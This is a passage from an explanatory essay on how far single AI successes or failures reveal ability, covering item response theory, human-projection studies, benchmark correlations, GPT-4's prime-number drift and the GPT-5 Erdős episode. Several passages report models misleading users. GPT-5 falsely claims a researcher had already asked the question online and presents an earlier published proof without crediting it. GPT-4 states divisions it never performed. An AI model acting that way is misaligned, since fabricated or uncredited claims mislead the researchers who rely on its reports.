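De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, go further and argue that people must be able to share and learn from a proof, so these outputs do not qualify. They are proposing a stricter definition of "proof" than mathematicians have used. Mathematicians relied for decades on the classification of finite simple groups, although Quanta Magazine reports that no person had ever understood all of its proof. The loss De Toffoli and Duede describe is real, but it may be temporary. By 22 November, two days after the release, Rubinstein had a 265-page guide to the proof for the original hypothesis, written with help from Claude and two other AI systems. The guide was far from finished, since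 it rested on thirteen assumptions it did not prove. Experts had started explaining the quasi-Riemann proof in less than two weeks.

How much understanding matters also depends on the field. A company that packs goods into bins can benefit from a rule like the one FunSearch found even if nobody can explain why it works. Most number theorists already believe the Riemann hypothesis is true, so confirmation that didn't explain why would be of less use to them.

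### The four arguments of 2023

GPT-4o struggled to multiply four-digit numbers, yet it planned a protein-design project that produced two promising molecules, with specialised software doing the calculations. This is evidence against the argument that a model cannot reason without reliable arithmetic. The models behind the 2026 results can multiply, so their successes are not evidence either way.

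In June 2026, ChatGPT failed to count the n's in the days of the week, weeks after an OpenAI model had disproved a conjecture of Erdős. The two were probably different models, but they came from the same line of development. Nobody would have predicted this combination from experience with people, because a person who could not do the count would not disprove the conjecture.

The complaint that models are wrong too often was correct in 2023 and still applies to unchecked output, as the graders of First Proof found. It turned out to be a reason to build better checks, which Arkoudas had recommended and Tao had assumed in his forecast for 2026.

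Critics who blamed the design of language models were right that the models needed other components. Marcus had asked for a component that reasons over facts, and the Riemann proof depended on Lean, which follows strict rules instead of making predictions. But the ideas in the proof came from an expert working with a general language model, rather than from the collection of small specialised models that Bender, Bergstrom and West had expected.

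## Does failing an easy task predict failing a hard one?

Among people, failing an easy task usually does predict failing a hard one. A pupil who cannot add fractions will almost certainly fail a calculus exam. Arkoudas relied on this pattern when he judged GPT-4's mistakes as he would have judged a person's. Language models may not follow it, because things that make a question hard for people, such as obscure facts or tedious working, can be much less of an obstacle to a network trained on a large part of the internet.

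### The model of ability behind exams

Designers of standardised tests use a mathematical version of the teacher's rule, called item response theory. It describes each person by one number for ability, θ, and each question by one number for difficulty, δ. In a common version, the chance of a right answer is

1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ))

The chance is one half when ability equals difficulty. It rises with ability and falls with difficulty. Suppose a weak pupil has an ability of 0 and a strong pupil an ability of 2, while an easy question has a difficulty of −2 and a hard one a difficulty of 2:

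| | Weak pupil | Strong pupil |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of failing the easy question | 11.9% | 1.8% |
| Chance of failing the hard question | 88.1% | 50.0% |

The weak pupil is 6.6 times as likely as the strong one to fail the easy question, but only 1.8 times as likely to fail the hard one. A mistake on the easy question is therefore much stronger evidence of low ability. Solving the hard question, however, is stronger evidence of high ability than solving the easy one.

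This reasoning works only if a single number can describe a person's ability on all the questions and everyone finds the same questions hard. The second condition can fail even among people. Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, give the example of a non-native speaker whose basic grammar mistakes look like signs of a poor education, though they are basic only for someone who grew up with the language.

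Dreyfuss and Raux suspected that people make the same error about AI, and called it human projection. In their model, a person's idea of how hard a task is for an AI is a mixture:

perceived difficulty = λ × difficulty for people + (1 − λ) × true difficulty for the AI

When λ is 0, the person judges the AI correctly. When λ is 1, the person assumes that whatever is hard for people is equally hard for the AI.

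### 414 school problems

To test this, Dreyfuss and Raux collected 414 multiple-choice problems from an international mathematics test for pupils from fourth grade to the end of high school. Adults answered the problems online, giving about 41 answers per problem on average. Dreyfuss and Raux defined a problem's human difficulty as the percentage of people who got it wrong, which ranged from 0 to 92.

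They then gave each problem once to ChatGPT, in the GPT-3.5 version of August 2023. It solved 82% of them, compared with 67% for people. But it failed about a fifth of the problems at every level of difficulty, including those that nearly all adults solved. No human test-taker showed this pattern. For ChatGPT, a mistake on an easy problem was no stronger a sign of poor overall performance than a mistake on a hard one.

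Calling this result "no correlation" slightly overstates it. The estimated slope was −0.1 percentage points of accuracy for each point of human difficulty, with a standard error of the same size. Over the whole range of difficulty, that would be a drop of about nine percentage points, which 414 problems are too few to distinguish from no drop. Dreyfuss and Raux also warned that the result describes an old model and should not be read as a general fact about AI.

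### What people expected of ChatGPT

In the next experiment, 911 people estimated the chance that ChatGPT had solved particular problems, and 222 others did the same for a randomly chosen person. Neither group knew about the other. Each participant first tried to solve the problems and earned a little money for accurate estimates.

On average, people expected ChatGPT to get 80% of the problems right, which was almost exactly its true score. They gave it about a 90% chance of solving the easiest problems and a 65% chance of solving the hardest, but its real accuracy hardly changed with difficulty. The drop they expected was about half as large as the one they expected for a human test-taker, from about 85% to 30%.

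Participants then estimated the chance of success on one hard problem, saw whether ChatGPT or the person had solved a different problem, and revised their estimate. Critics in 2023 made a similar inference when they took failure on an easy task as evidence about a hard one. The regression results imply that failing an easy problem lowered the estimate for ChatGPT by about 5 percentage points more than failing a hard one did. For a human test-taker, the extra drop was about 11 points. The difference was larger for successes, since solving a hard problem raised the estimate for ChatGPT by about 13 points more than solving an easy one did.

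People treated failures on easy tasks as especially bad signs, but less so for ChatGPT than for a person. They were more impressed by successes on hard tasks than put off by failures on easy ones, so judging a model this way can also lead people to trust it too much.

### Choosing who does the work

Dreyfuss and Raux also tested whether experience corrects these expectations. They sorted problems into an easy set, of which people got 78% right, and a hard set, of which people got 23% right. They chose the problems so that the AI got 66% of each set right. Participants gave 60 problems, one at a time, to either a person or the AI and saw each result. They then chose who would do ten more problems from each set.

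The best choice is to give the easy problems to people and the hard ones to the AI, which yields an average of 14.4 right answers out of 20. Giving everything to the AI yields 13.2, and giving everything to people yields 10.1. Dreyfuss and Raux proved that someone who fully projects human difficulty onto the AI cannot settle on the best choice. When the AI beats people at the hard problems, this person concludes that the AI has more ability and must beat them at the easy ones too.

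The researchers presented the AI to 59 participants as "Morgan", with a humanlike logo and answers that appeared as if someone were typing them. With another 58, they called it a black box and avoided describing it in human terms.

| Final choice | "Morgan" | Black box |
|---|---|---|
| AI does all the problems | 34% | 15% |
| AI does only the hard problems (the best choice) | 55% | 73% |

The humanlike presentation led more people to overuse the AI, but most participants in both groups found the best choice, so few can still have been projecting fully after seeing 60 results. The evidence that the black box improved choices is weaker than the evidence that it reduced overuse, because in an earlier and larger sample it reduced overuse but did not lead more people to the best choice. Dreyfuss and Raux thought many of those participants had misjudged which set was harder for people, so they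 labelled the sets "grade school" and "high school" for the second sample.

### Useless answers, strange and ordinary

The last experiment used Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData. Dewey matches a user's question to a collection of answers that people have checked. When the match fails, the user gets a sound answer to a different question. If a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, an answer about where in the car to install the seat is useless, but a person might have misheard the question that way. An answer about the best brand of baby food is just as useless and much stranger.

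Dreyfuss and Raux found five pairs of real exchanges in which parents had rated the two answers equally useless, but had judged one a far less reasonable misunderstanding than the other. They then showed 905 current or expecting parents three helpful exchanges followed by two useless ones. The useless answers were reasonable mistakes for one group and strange ones for the other.

The strange mistakes lowered estimates of the chatbot's accuracy by 80% more than the reasonable ones did, and lowered trust by 75% more. Afterwards, 39% of the parents who had seen strange mistakes chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of the others. Within three weeks, 1.3% of the first group and 3.3% of the second had used the chatbot. These were only about 6 and 15 people, so the effect on use is much less certain than the effect on trust.

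Dewey was accurate overall, and its strange mistakes came from a matching program that doesn't measure similarity the way people do. If a person answered a question about car seats with advice on baby food, they would be confused or not listening, and would probably get other questions wrong too. When Dewey made the same mistake, it meant only that one match had failed. Many of the parents who lost trust in Dewey were rejecting a tool that would usually have helped them.

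### How far people generalise from one answer

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied the same habit over a much wider range of subjects. They used 16,347 questions from 79 benchmark tasks, including law, medicine, mathematics and logic puzzles. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer one question correctly, saw its answer to another, and then revised their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgements.

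For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. When they did, the changes were regular enough for BERT, a small language model, to predict fairly well. BERT's predictions suggest that wrong answers change people's minds more often than right ones. The average predicted probability of a change was 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. In one example, a right answer to a basic question about colour would hardly affect expectations about a complex chemistry question, but a wrong answer probably would. This matches the ability model, although the researchers caution that such examples do not hold everywhere.

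People were often wrong when they used a model's answer to one question to predict how it would do on another. Llama 2 correctly worked out an economic quantity from figures for income and saving, which made people more confident that it could do a short sum with small positive and negative numbers, but it got the sum wrong. It also kept track of which football player was in which position in one puzzle, then failed a puzzle with almost the same wording.

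Vafa and colleagues then compared eight models by how well people's expectations fitted the models' real answers. Each pair of questions earned a score of

y × b + α × (1 − y) × (1 − b)

where *y* is 1 if the model's answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, *b* is the person's estimated belief that it is right, and α is the weight on mistakes. With equal weights, GPT-4 came first. With α at 99, which suits a user who acts only when at least 99% sure, it came last. The researchers concluded that larger models can inspire false confidence.

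The gap between the models is tiny, however. Because mistakes carry so much weight, the score is roughly people's average doubt about a model's wrong answers. GPT-4 scored 0.379 and the best model, the much smaller Alpaca, scored 0.392, so people would have given GPT-4's wrong answers about a 62% chance of being right and Alpaca's about 61%. BERT predicted these beliefs, and each score is based on 500 sampled pairs of questions. The more worrying finding is that predicted confidence in wrong answers was around 60% for every model.

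### An experiment that found no extra penalty

The experiment in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) did not support the preregistered prediction that mistakes on easy tasks would reduce people's reliance on AI more than mistakes on hard tasks.

In one experiment, 577 participants watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams, from a simple chain of three boxes to a branching one of seven. The researchers decided in advance whether the tool would make one, three or five mistakes, and whether they would be on the simplest or the most complex diagrams. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success, so a higher bid meant more confidence in the tool.

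The average bid fell from 27 cents after one mistake to 24 after three and 21 after five. Bids averaged 23 cents after mistakes on easy diagrams and 25 after mistakes on hard ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. However, mistakes on easy diagrams reduced people's general expectations of how useful AI would be to them. In an exploratory analysis, people who rarely read or watch anything about AI seemed to react more strongly to mistakes on easy diagrams.

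These results are compatible with Dreyfuss and Raux's, though they appear to conflict. In Dreyfuss and Raux's experiment, an easy failure reduced the estimated chance of success by only about 5 percentage points more than a hard one. For a reward of 50 cents, that difference is worth 2.5 cents, and Anthis and colleagues had designed their study to detect effects of about 5 cents. The settings also differed. Someone who has seen ten attempts at similar diagrams can learn which ones the tool gets wrong, whereas someone who has seen one answer has to guess how the tool will do on everything else.

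The studies agree that people generalise from a model's mistakes, but differ on how much extra weight people give to mistakes on easy tasks. That weight seems to depend on how much else people have seen the model do. More evidence doesn't always correct people's expectations, however. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expected an AI's different abilities to be highly correlated even after seeing evidence to the contrary.

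### Easy failures in real models

People's expectations would do no harm if models had difficulty with the same things as people. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) reports the largest test of this. The researchers tested 32 models from OpenAI's GPT family, Meta's LLaMA family and the openly developed BLOOM family. The tasks were adding numbers of up to 100 digits, unscrambling words, naming large cities near a given place, answering science questions and transforming information, for example by rearranging a timetable. The researchers worded each question in 15 ways.

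Difficulty was rated from 0 to 100, according to how often people expected an average person to fail. Unscrambling "efe" into "fee" scored 18, and finding "acknowledgements" in a jumble of 16 letters scored 97.

Accuracy fell as questions got harder for people, and the correlations were high in nearly every case. So on these tasks, unlike on the school problems, people's sense of difficulty was a useful guide to a model's errors. But with few exceptions, the models made mistakes even on the easiest questions. The main exception was GPT-4 on the science questions, which it answered almost perfectly up to medium difficulty. No LLaMA model reached 60% on the easiest questions of any task, after allowing for guessing on the science questions. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on questions of medium and high difficulty, with no clear gain on the easy ones.

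The range of the questions probably explains much of the difference from Dreyfuss and Raux's result. People and models both fail at sums with 100-digit numbers and at graduate-level chemistry, so including such questions produces a correlation. ChatGPT could solve nearly all of the school problems. For addition, Zhou and colleagues measured difficulty by the number of carries, which also grows with the length of the numbers. Singh and Strouse had found that carries had no clear effect on GPT-3.5's accuracy in seven- to nine-digit addition, so the models' errors may have come from length instead.

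The easy failures were dangerous partly because the newer models seldom declined to answer. Older models often gave responses that were plainly not answers, while GPT-4 nearly always gave a plausible answer. When Zhou and colleagues asked people to check the models' answers, many accepted wrong ones. The models and the people checking them were both reliable only on easy additions and on a wider range of anagrams.

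### Newer models

The *Nature* study left out models that use tools or reason at length. In a separate online document, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues collected dozens of examples of similar behaviour in newer models, including o1-preview, o1-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They describe these examples as anecdotal. Malek and colleagues provide better evidence of this behaviour, since o1 did worse on well-known puzzles after they had made the puzzles easier.

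In some later tests, errors do increase with difficulty. *RELIC* (2025) gave models the rules of an artificial language and asked whether a string of words obeyed them. Accuracy fell towards chance as the number of rules increased and the strings grew longer, and largely the same examples were hard for most of the models. Difficulty can therefore be ranked similarly across models, at least when the task is uniform and its difficulty comes from length and complexity.

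Other tests show that a model can do worse on easier problems than on harder ones. *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that a small reasoning model based on DeepSeek-R1, when tested in Swahili, got 4.5% of the easier problems right but 35.7% of those at the next level. It had mostly kept to Swahili on the easier problems and almost always switched languages on the harder ones. The switch probably helped because the model reasons better in a language that dominated its training.

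Models' own ratings of difficulty don't predict their failures well either. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) had models rate the problems in a graduate economics exam from 1 to 10. The models identified the hardest problems, but otherwise their ratings were barely related to whether they succeeded. Adding an irrelevant detail to a problem lowered accuracy by about 13 percentage points on average, and the drop was largest on problems the models had rated easy.

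### Scores that rise together

The evidence so far concerns which questions a given model gets wrong. Across many models, however, those that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others.

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) analysed the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks. The average correlation between two tasks was 0.56, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The correlation was 0.85 between GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems, and MMLU, a set of academic and professional questions. In this group, models that were weak at school mathematics tended to be weak in law, medicine and history too.

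Not every skill followed the pattern. GSM8K scores correlated only weakly with the ability to tell whether a film review was positive (0.12) and with scores on a test of English grammar (0.15). Burnell and colleagues concluded that three separate abilities best explained the scores: reasoning, comprehension and predicting text. Training models to follow instructions was associated with better reasoning but worse text prediction. The three groupings are tentative because the study covered only 29 models, none as strong as GPT-4.

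Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, used a much larger sample of 591 models, each scored on 12 tests. Scores on every pair of tests were positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.73. Psychologists have known since 1904 that people's scores on different mental tests are also positively correlated, and they usually attribute 40–50% of the variation to a single general factor. In the language models, one factor accounted for 66%. The test most closely related to that factor had questions on statistics, algebra and econometrics.

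Ilić and Gignac suggest that the factor was stronger in the models than in people partly because the tests were long and gave very consistent results, and partly because the tests covered a narrower range of abilities. No test required spatial reasoning, for example. Many of the models were also adapted from the same few originals. The researchers removed near-duplicates by comparing scores and names, but models with different names can still share most of their training.

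Later studies found the pattern in newer models too. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), one factor explained 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. In *One Capability or Many?* (2026), which covered the strongest models, the figure was 79%.

### Why both findings can be true

Imagine three models that make mistakes completely at random, so that human difficulty has no effect on them:

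| | Easy questions right | Hard questions right |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 60% |
| Model B | 80% | 80% |
| Model C | 95% | 95% |

Across the three models, scores on easy and hard questions are perfectly correlated, so anyone choosing among them could test only the easy questions and still pick the best. But someone who already knows they are using model B learns nothing about how it will do on hard questions from watching it fail an easy one, because its chance of getting the next hard question right is 80% whether or not it failed.

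ChatGPT's results on the school problems resemble one row of this table, while Burnell and colleagues and Ilić and Gignac both compared rows. In the ability model, a single number describes the differences between language models fairly well, perhaps better than it describes the differences between people. But questions that people find easy are not necessarily easy for a language model.

A failure on a simple task could therefore be informative in 2023 to someone who did not know which model they were using, because weaker models failed such tasks more often. GPT-4's users knew which model they had and could look up its results on dozens of exams and benchmarks, which were far better evidence of its general ability than one wrong multiplication answer.

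Some kinds of arithmetic were also much better than others for telling models apart. Scores on school word problems closely tracked general ability. ChatGPT and GPT-4 scored almost the same on three-digit multiplication, although GPT-4 was much better at college science problems and invented far fewer references. Anyone who judged the two by their multiplication would have thought them almost equally useful to a scientist.

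Developers who use more data and larger networks tend to improve many skills at once, so the correlations also don't show that other abilities depend on arithmetic. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between a model's size and its general ability. Improving arithmetic alone does not improve other skills. Wei's tiny network, for example, multiplied without error but could do nothing else.

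High scores on many tasks don't guarantee a high score on a new one either. In *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, Deveci and Ataman (2025) compared 52 benchmarks that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had used for their models. Scores on benchmarks of the same type generally rose and fell together, but models often scored lower on a new, harder benchmark in the same area. The new questions may really have been harder, or the models may have seen the old ones in training.

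The same limit applies to a model's everyday work. OpenAI's agents were about three times as successful at monitoring training runs as at writing code to serve finished models, and a researcher could not have used a single ability score to decide which of the two jobs to hand over.

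## What can one example show about a model, and how should it be tested?

A verified correct answer shows that a model can do a task with that wording and those tools, while a wrong answer shows only that it did not do the task on that occasion. Neither shows how often the model is right, which a researcher needs to know when deciding whether to use it.

A single attempt barely narrows the range of plausible success rates for a model. A model that succeeds 95% of the time still fails one attempt in 20, so at the usual 95% confidence level, one failure rules out only success rates above 95%. By the same reasoning, one success rules out only rates below 5%.

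One example can still refute a sweeping claim. GPT-4's wrong product of 1405 and 1421 refuted the claim that it always multiplied correctly, and an OpenAI model's disproof of Erdős's conjecture refuted the claim that language models could never settle an important open problem. But people go wrong when they use one example to support a claim about what usually happens.

### What a failure leaves open

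In July 2020, Gwern (2020), a writer who had been experimenting with GPT-3, reminded other users: "Sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence." Sampling means having the model generate answers. He added that when GPT-3 failed him, he usually found a wording and settings that worked eventually. On his website, he argued that the question is therefore "whether any prompt works". He compared testing a model to giving a child an IQ test, which is hard to ace by accident but easy to fail on purpose. A psychologist has to consider whether the child is frightened, bored or not a native speaker.

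Marcus and Davis used AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on an adapted version of GPT-3, to search for questions that GPT-3 would fail. When Douglas Summers-Stay put the failed questions to GPT-3 itself, it solved half of them. The game might also have answered some of those correctly on a second try, so its settings may not explain the whole difference.

Gwern did not take the second half of his remark literally. Read that way, it would mean that nobody could ever show that a model lacks an ability, because nobody can try every prompt. He tested whether GPT-3 could learn from examples to judge parity (whether a count is odd or even), and the probabilities it gave to the two possible answers stayed at almost exactly 50:50 however many examples he added. A model that had partly learned the rule would have given the right answer a higher probability, so this is much better evidence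 of a missing ability than a list of wrong answers.

The first half of the remark has problems too. *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense* shows GPT-3 answering absurd questions as if they made sense, for example by replying that the sun has one eye. A LessWrong user reported that GPT-3 could often tell sense from nonsense when instructed to answer nonsense with "yo be real". Davis (2022) suspected that it was instead separating ordinary questions from unusual ones. He added "I don't know" as a third option and tried some questions of his own. GPT-3 did better than chance, but it dismissed as nonsense the question of whether there are as many muses as planets. It also answered correctly that a solar eclipse would be visible in Buffalo on 8 April 2024, but then gave the same answer for 7 April.

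Anyone who saw only the first eclipse answer would have concluded that GPT-3 knew the date. Further questions are needed to find out what skill produced a right answer.

Psychologists have faced this problem for longer. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, separates what a system knows (its competence) from what it does in a test (its performance). Babies, for example, probably expect things to fall, since they stare longer at an object floating in mid-air than at one resting on a surface. They probably drop their toys because they can't yet control their hands, not because they know nothing about gravity.

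A fair test can also confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees may not have the right vocal tract for English, so researchers raised one, Nim Chimpsky, among people and taught him sign language instead. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar. Because he failed even when he didn't have to speak, it became safer to conclude that he lacked the capacity for language.

Firestone recommends three ways to compare people and machines fairly: giving the machine human limits, giving people the machine's limits, or giving each a version of the task that suits it. Asking people to multiply two four-digit numbers instantly in their heads would give them GPT-4's limits, and nearly all of them would fail. Writing long numbers with commas suited the task to GPT-4 and removed most of its errors in adding them. But examples with full working did not fix its multiplication of large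 numbers, so in 2023 that failure looked more like Nim's than like the babies'.

It isn't always clear which limits are superficial. Having to answer without written working could be an unfair handicap, like a chimpanzee's throat, or keeping track of intermediate results could be part of knowing how to multiply. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) nevertheless applies the distinction to language models. The blog post *Performance and Competence* reports the roboticist Rodney Brooks's more basic objection that when a person does one sophisticated thing, we can assume they can do many others, but we can't assume this of a machine. If he is right, we should be just as cautious about generalizing from a machine's failures.

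Performance may be all that matters to a scientist choosing a tool, because an ability that appears only with a prompt nobody has found is no use in the laboratory.

### How far should one failure change an estimate?

Bayes' rule gives the answer, provided one knows how often capable and incapable models fail:

odds after the failure = odds before × P(failure | capable) / P(failure | incapable)

Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a model can do a difficult job, and then sees it fail an easy task. Among people, such a failure might be 30 times as likely from someone who can't do the job as from someone who can. If the same ratio held for models, the odds that the model can do the job would fall from 1:1 to 1:30, or a chance of about 3%. If the failure is only 1.25 times as likely from an incapable model as from a capable one, the chance falls to about 44%.

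Both ratios are invented, and the whole conclusion depends on which one is closer to the truth. Only testing can settle that. For a simpler question, the studies of 2023 and 2024 already supply the numbers. Suppose a user doesn't know whether a chatbot runs on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, considers the two equally likely, and sees one mistake:

| Mistake | Rate for GPT-4 | Rate for GPT-3.5 | Ratio | Chance that it is GPT-4 after the mistake |
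|---|---|---|---|---|
| A wrong three-digit product | 41% | 45% | 1.1 | 48% |
| An invented reference | 5.4% | 36.0% | 6.7 | 13% |

A reader can infer a good deal about which model wrote an answer from an invented reference, but almost nothing from a multiplication error, even though such an error looks damning in a person.

Weak evidence can add up. If ten failures each have a likelihood ratio of 1.25, the ratios multiply to 9.3, which would lower a belief from 50% to about 10%. But this works only if the failures are independent, and asking the same question ten times may just produce the same mistake each time.

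### How many right answers are enough?

A run of successes needs similar care. If a model gets *n* random questions right and none wrong, the highest error rate that is still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a model gets five out of five answers right, its error rate could still be as high as about 45%, at 95% confidence. GPT-5.5 and two other models each scored 35 out of 35 on Anand's multiplication test, which lowers that limit to about 8%. Lowering it below 1% takes 299 right answers in a row.

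At an error rate of 8%, a calculation that needs 50 such multiplications would have all of them right in fewer than 2% of attempts. The formula also assumes that the questions were chosen at random from those the user cares about, but Anand's seven fixed products were not chosen that way.

### The prime numbers of 2023

A larger sample doesn't help if all its questions are of one kind. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, July 2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In the first edition, each version answered 500 questions of the form "Is 17077 a prime number?" GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 7.4% to 86.8%. Confino (2023) reported GPT-4's result in Fortune as a fall from 98% to 2% on "a simple math problem", and many users who already suspected that GPT-4 was getting worse felt vindicated.

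A score of 2.4% on yes-or-no questions should have looked odd. Random guessing gets about half right, so a model that is nearly always wrong must be giving the same answer nearly every time.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University published the explanation in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* All 500 numbers in the test were prime, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100% and one that always answered "no" would have scored zero. When they tried 500 composite (non-prime) numbers, the March version of GPT-4 almost always called them prime, while the June version almost always called them composite. GPT-3.5 had changed in the opposite direction. They concluded that all four versions were "equally awful" and that only the default answer had changed.

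They also found that, for 19,997, the March version listed every prime it needed to try as a divisor and then, without doing any of the divisions, stated that none worked.

Chen and colleagues later revised the paper and added 500 composite numbers. On the balanced set, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, a drop of 33 points instead of the original 95, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The June version of GPT-4 classified 98.7% of all the numbers as composite.

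But 84% is well above guessing, so the March version did less badly than the others on this test. The difference comes from the choice of composite numbers. To rule out shortcuts, Narayanan and Kapoor used only products of two primes with no factor below 30. Chen and colleagues chose numbers at random between 1,000 and 20,000, where only about one composite in 20 has no factor below 30. About two-thirds of the composites in that range are even or end in 5. A model that called those composite and everything else prime would get all the primes and two-thirds of the composites right, and would score about 84%.

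That matches the March version's score, which doesn't prove that GPT-4 used this rule but does show how little knowledge of prime numbers the score required. In one case the model did try a division, and incorrectly wrote that 4323 divided by 3 leaves a remainder.

Another change explains more of the decline. The questions asked GPT-4 to think step by step. In March its answers averaged 638 characters, but in June they averaged four, about the length of "[No]". The revised paper also included a second task, counting the "happy" numbers in a short interval. A number is happy if replacing it with the sum of its squared digits, over and over, eventually gives 1. For example, 13 gives 1 + 9 = 10, and 10 gives 1. These are GPT-4's scores with and without the request for steps:

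| Task | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Prime or composite, step by step | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Prime or composite, answer only | 59.6% | 51.0% |
| Happy numbers, step by step | 83.6% | 35.2% |
| Happy numbers, answer only | 27.0% | 32.0% |

When both versions answered without writing out their working, the June version was somewhat worse on primes and somewhat better on happy numbers. Most of the steep drop in accuracy occurred because the June version didn't write out its working when asked to.

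A result on programming was even more misleading. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran exactly as delivered fell from 52% in March to 10% in June because the June version put formatting marks around its code. Once Chen and colleagues removed the marks, the June version solved 70% of the problems, compared with 52% for the March version.

Narayanan and Kapoor described this as a change in behaviour, not capability. Developers don't repeat a model's long first phase of training, but they regularly use cheaper training afterwards to adjust how it responds. The revised figures fit that account much better than they fit the headlines. James Zou, one of the paper's three researchers, said in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it was very difficult to tell in general whether the models were getting better or worse.

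But as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged, it is little comfort to users whose programs have stopped working that the model still has the ability and needs a new prompt.

### The "unsolved" problems of October 2025

Successes can mislead in the same way. In October 2025, Mark Sellke, a mathematician working at OpenAI, posted that GPT-5 had dealt with ten of Erdős's problems "listed as open" and made partial progress on eleven others. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice-president for science, then announced that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". GPT-5 had found published papers that already contained the solutions.

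The Decoder explained that "open" on Bloom's website means only that he doesn't know of a solution. Weil deleted his post. Marcus traced the affair to the ambiguity of "found a solution", which people took to mean that GPT-5 had discovered one.

Some critics then overinterpreted the blunder. Olson (2025), in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, took it as the latest sign that OpenAI's path to superintelligent machines was "ever fuzzier". An executive's mistaken post is evidence of how carefully he checks his announcements, but it provides hardly any evidence about what the company's models will be able to do. Seven months later, an OpenAI model did settle one of Erdős's conjectures. Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem that stumped humans* (2026) quotes the mathematician Daniel Litt, who called it the first result produced autonomously by an AI that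 he found exciting in itself.

The literature search was also an achievement. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), a report from OpenAI, describes two of the problems. One came from a 100-page paper with about 700 later citations, any of which might have contained the answer. GPT-5 Pro found the right one on the first try from a screenshot of the problem. The solution to the other was a brief side comment between two theorems in a 1961 paper, and most of the work behind it was in an earlier paper in German, which GPT-5 translated and explained.

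In a subtler case from the same report, Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan asked GPT-5 a question about error-correcting codes that had interested them for years. It first gave several false arguments, and claimed that one of the two researchers had already asked the question on a website and received the answer there. When they challenged it, it produced an elegant and correct proof. They were excited until they learned that Noga Alon had published the same proof nearly three years earlier. GPT-5 had not mentioned Alon, although GPT-5 Pro found his paper when they asked again.

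A proof checker would not have caught this, because the proof was correct. A correct proof isn't necessarily new, so researchers need to check novelty separately before claiming it.

Bloom and Tao have since begun posting GPT-5's unsuccessful searches on the website as a sign that a problem is probably unsolved. The more reliably the models find existing solutions, the stronger this evidence is. If they find 80% of existing solutions, and a problem has a 50% chance of having one, an unsuccessful search lowers that chance to about 17%.

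### Do benchmarks do better?

Benchmarks replace single examples with hundreds or thousands of questions, but Fodor, in *Line Goes Up?* (2025), argues that their scores also mislead. Questions and answers leak into the text models learn from. On one benchmark he cites, GPT-4 got 65% of the published physics questions right but only 26% of newly generated ones. Developers also make design choices that raise benchmark scores, so scores can rise faster than general ability even if no answers leak. Few benchmark designers have shown that high scores correlate with good performance on real tasks.

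Fodor proposes testing models with altered and deliberately awkward questions. He thinks such tests show that models learn shortcuts rather than the structure of problems.

Testers can prevent leaks by writing new questions and keeping them private, as the First Proof team did. The gap in physics scores may also have other causes, because the new questions could have differed in difficulty from the published ones.

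Fodor's doubt about real tasks is harder to answer. He points out that a problem may demand insight from a person but not from a model, which agrees with what Dreyfuss and Raux found about human difficulty. By the same reasoning, a model that fails at something easy for people doesn't necessarily lack insight. Questions chosen because models fail them are also a poor guide to how often models fail at ordinary work, but they can refute the claim that a model is robust, which was Fodor's main aim.

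In February 2025, he also doubted that reasoning models had overcome these weaknesses, and wanted to see them tested on novel problems before he believed the companies' scores. That was reasonable, and models have since solved novel problems in mathematics. The disproof of Erdős's conjecture could not have been in the training data, because nobody had found one before. But a model that can find such a disproof may still fail when someone changes one condition in a familiar puzzle, so his worry about robustness remains.

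### Will every failure soon be fixed?

People who watched GPT-4's famous mistakes disappear may be too quick to assume that any failure a critic points out today will be gone within a year or two. Three-digit multiplication fits that pattern well, but the cases that come to mind are a biased sample, because "AI couldn't do this and now it can" makes a better story than "AI still can't do this".

People will overestimate how many failures get fixed if they remember the fixed ones better. Suppose critics record 100 failures and developers fix 60 of them within two years. If people remember half of the fixed failures but only a tenth of the 40 that remain, they remember 30 that were fixed and 4 that weren't, so the share fixed seems to be 88% rather than 60%. Famous failures are also more likely than obscure ones to disappear, because models can memorise the answers. Some failures lasted. o3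 still failed about a quarter of the puzzles with obvious answers in 2025, and ChatGPT was still miscounting letters in June 2026.

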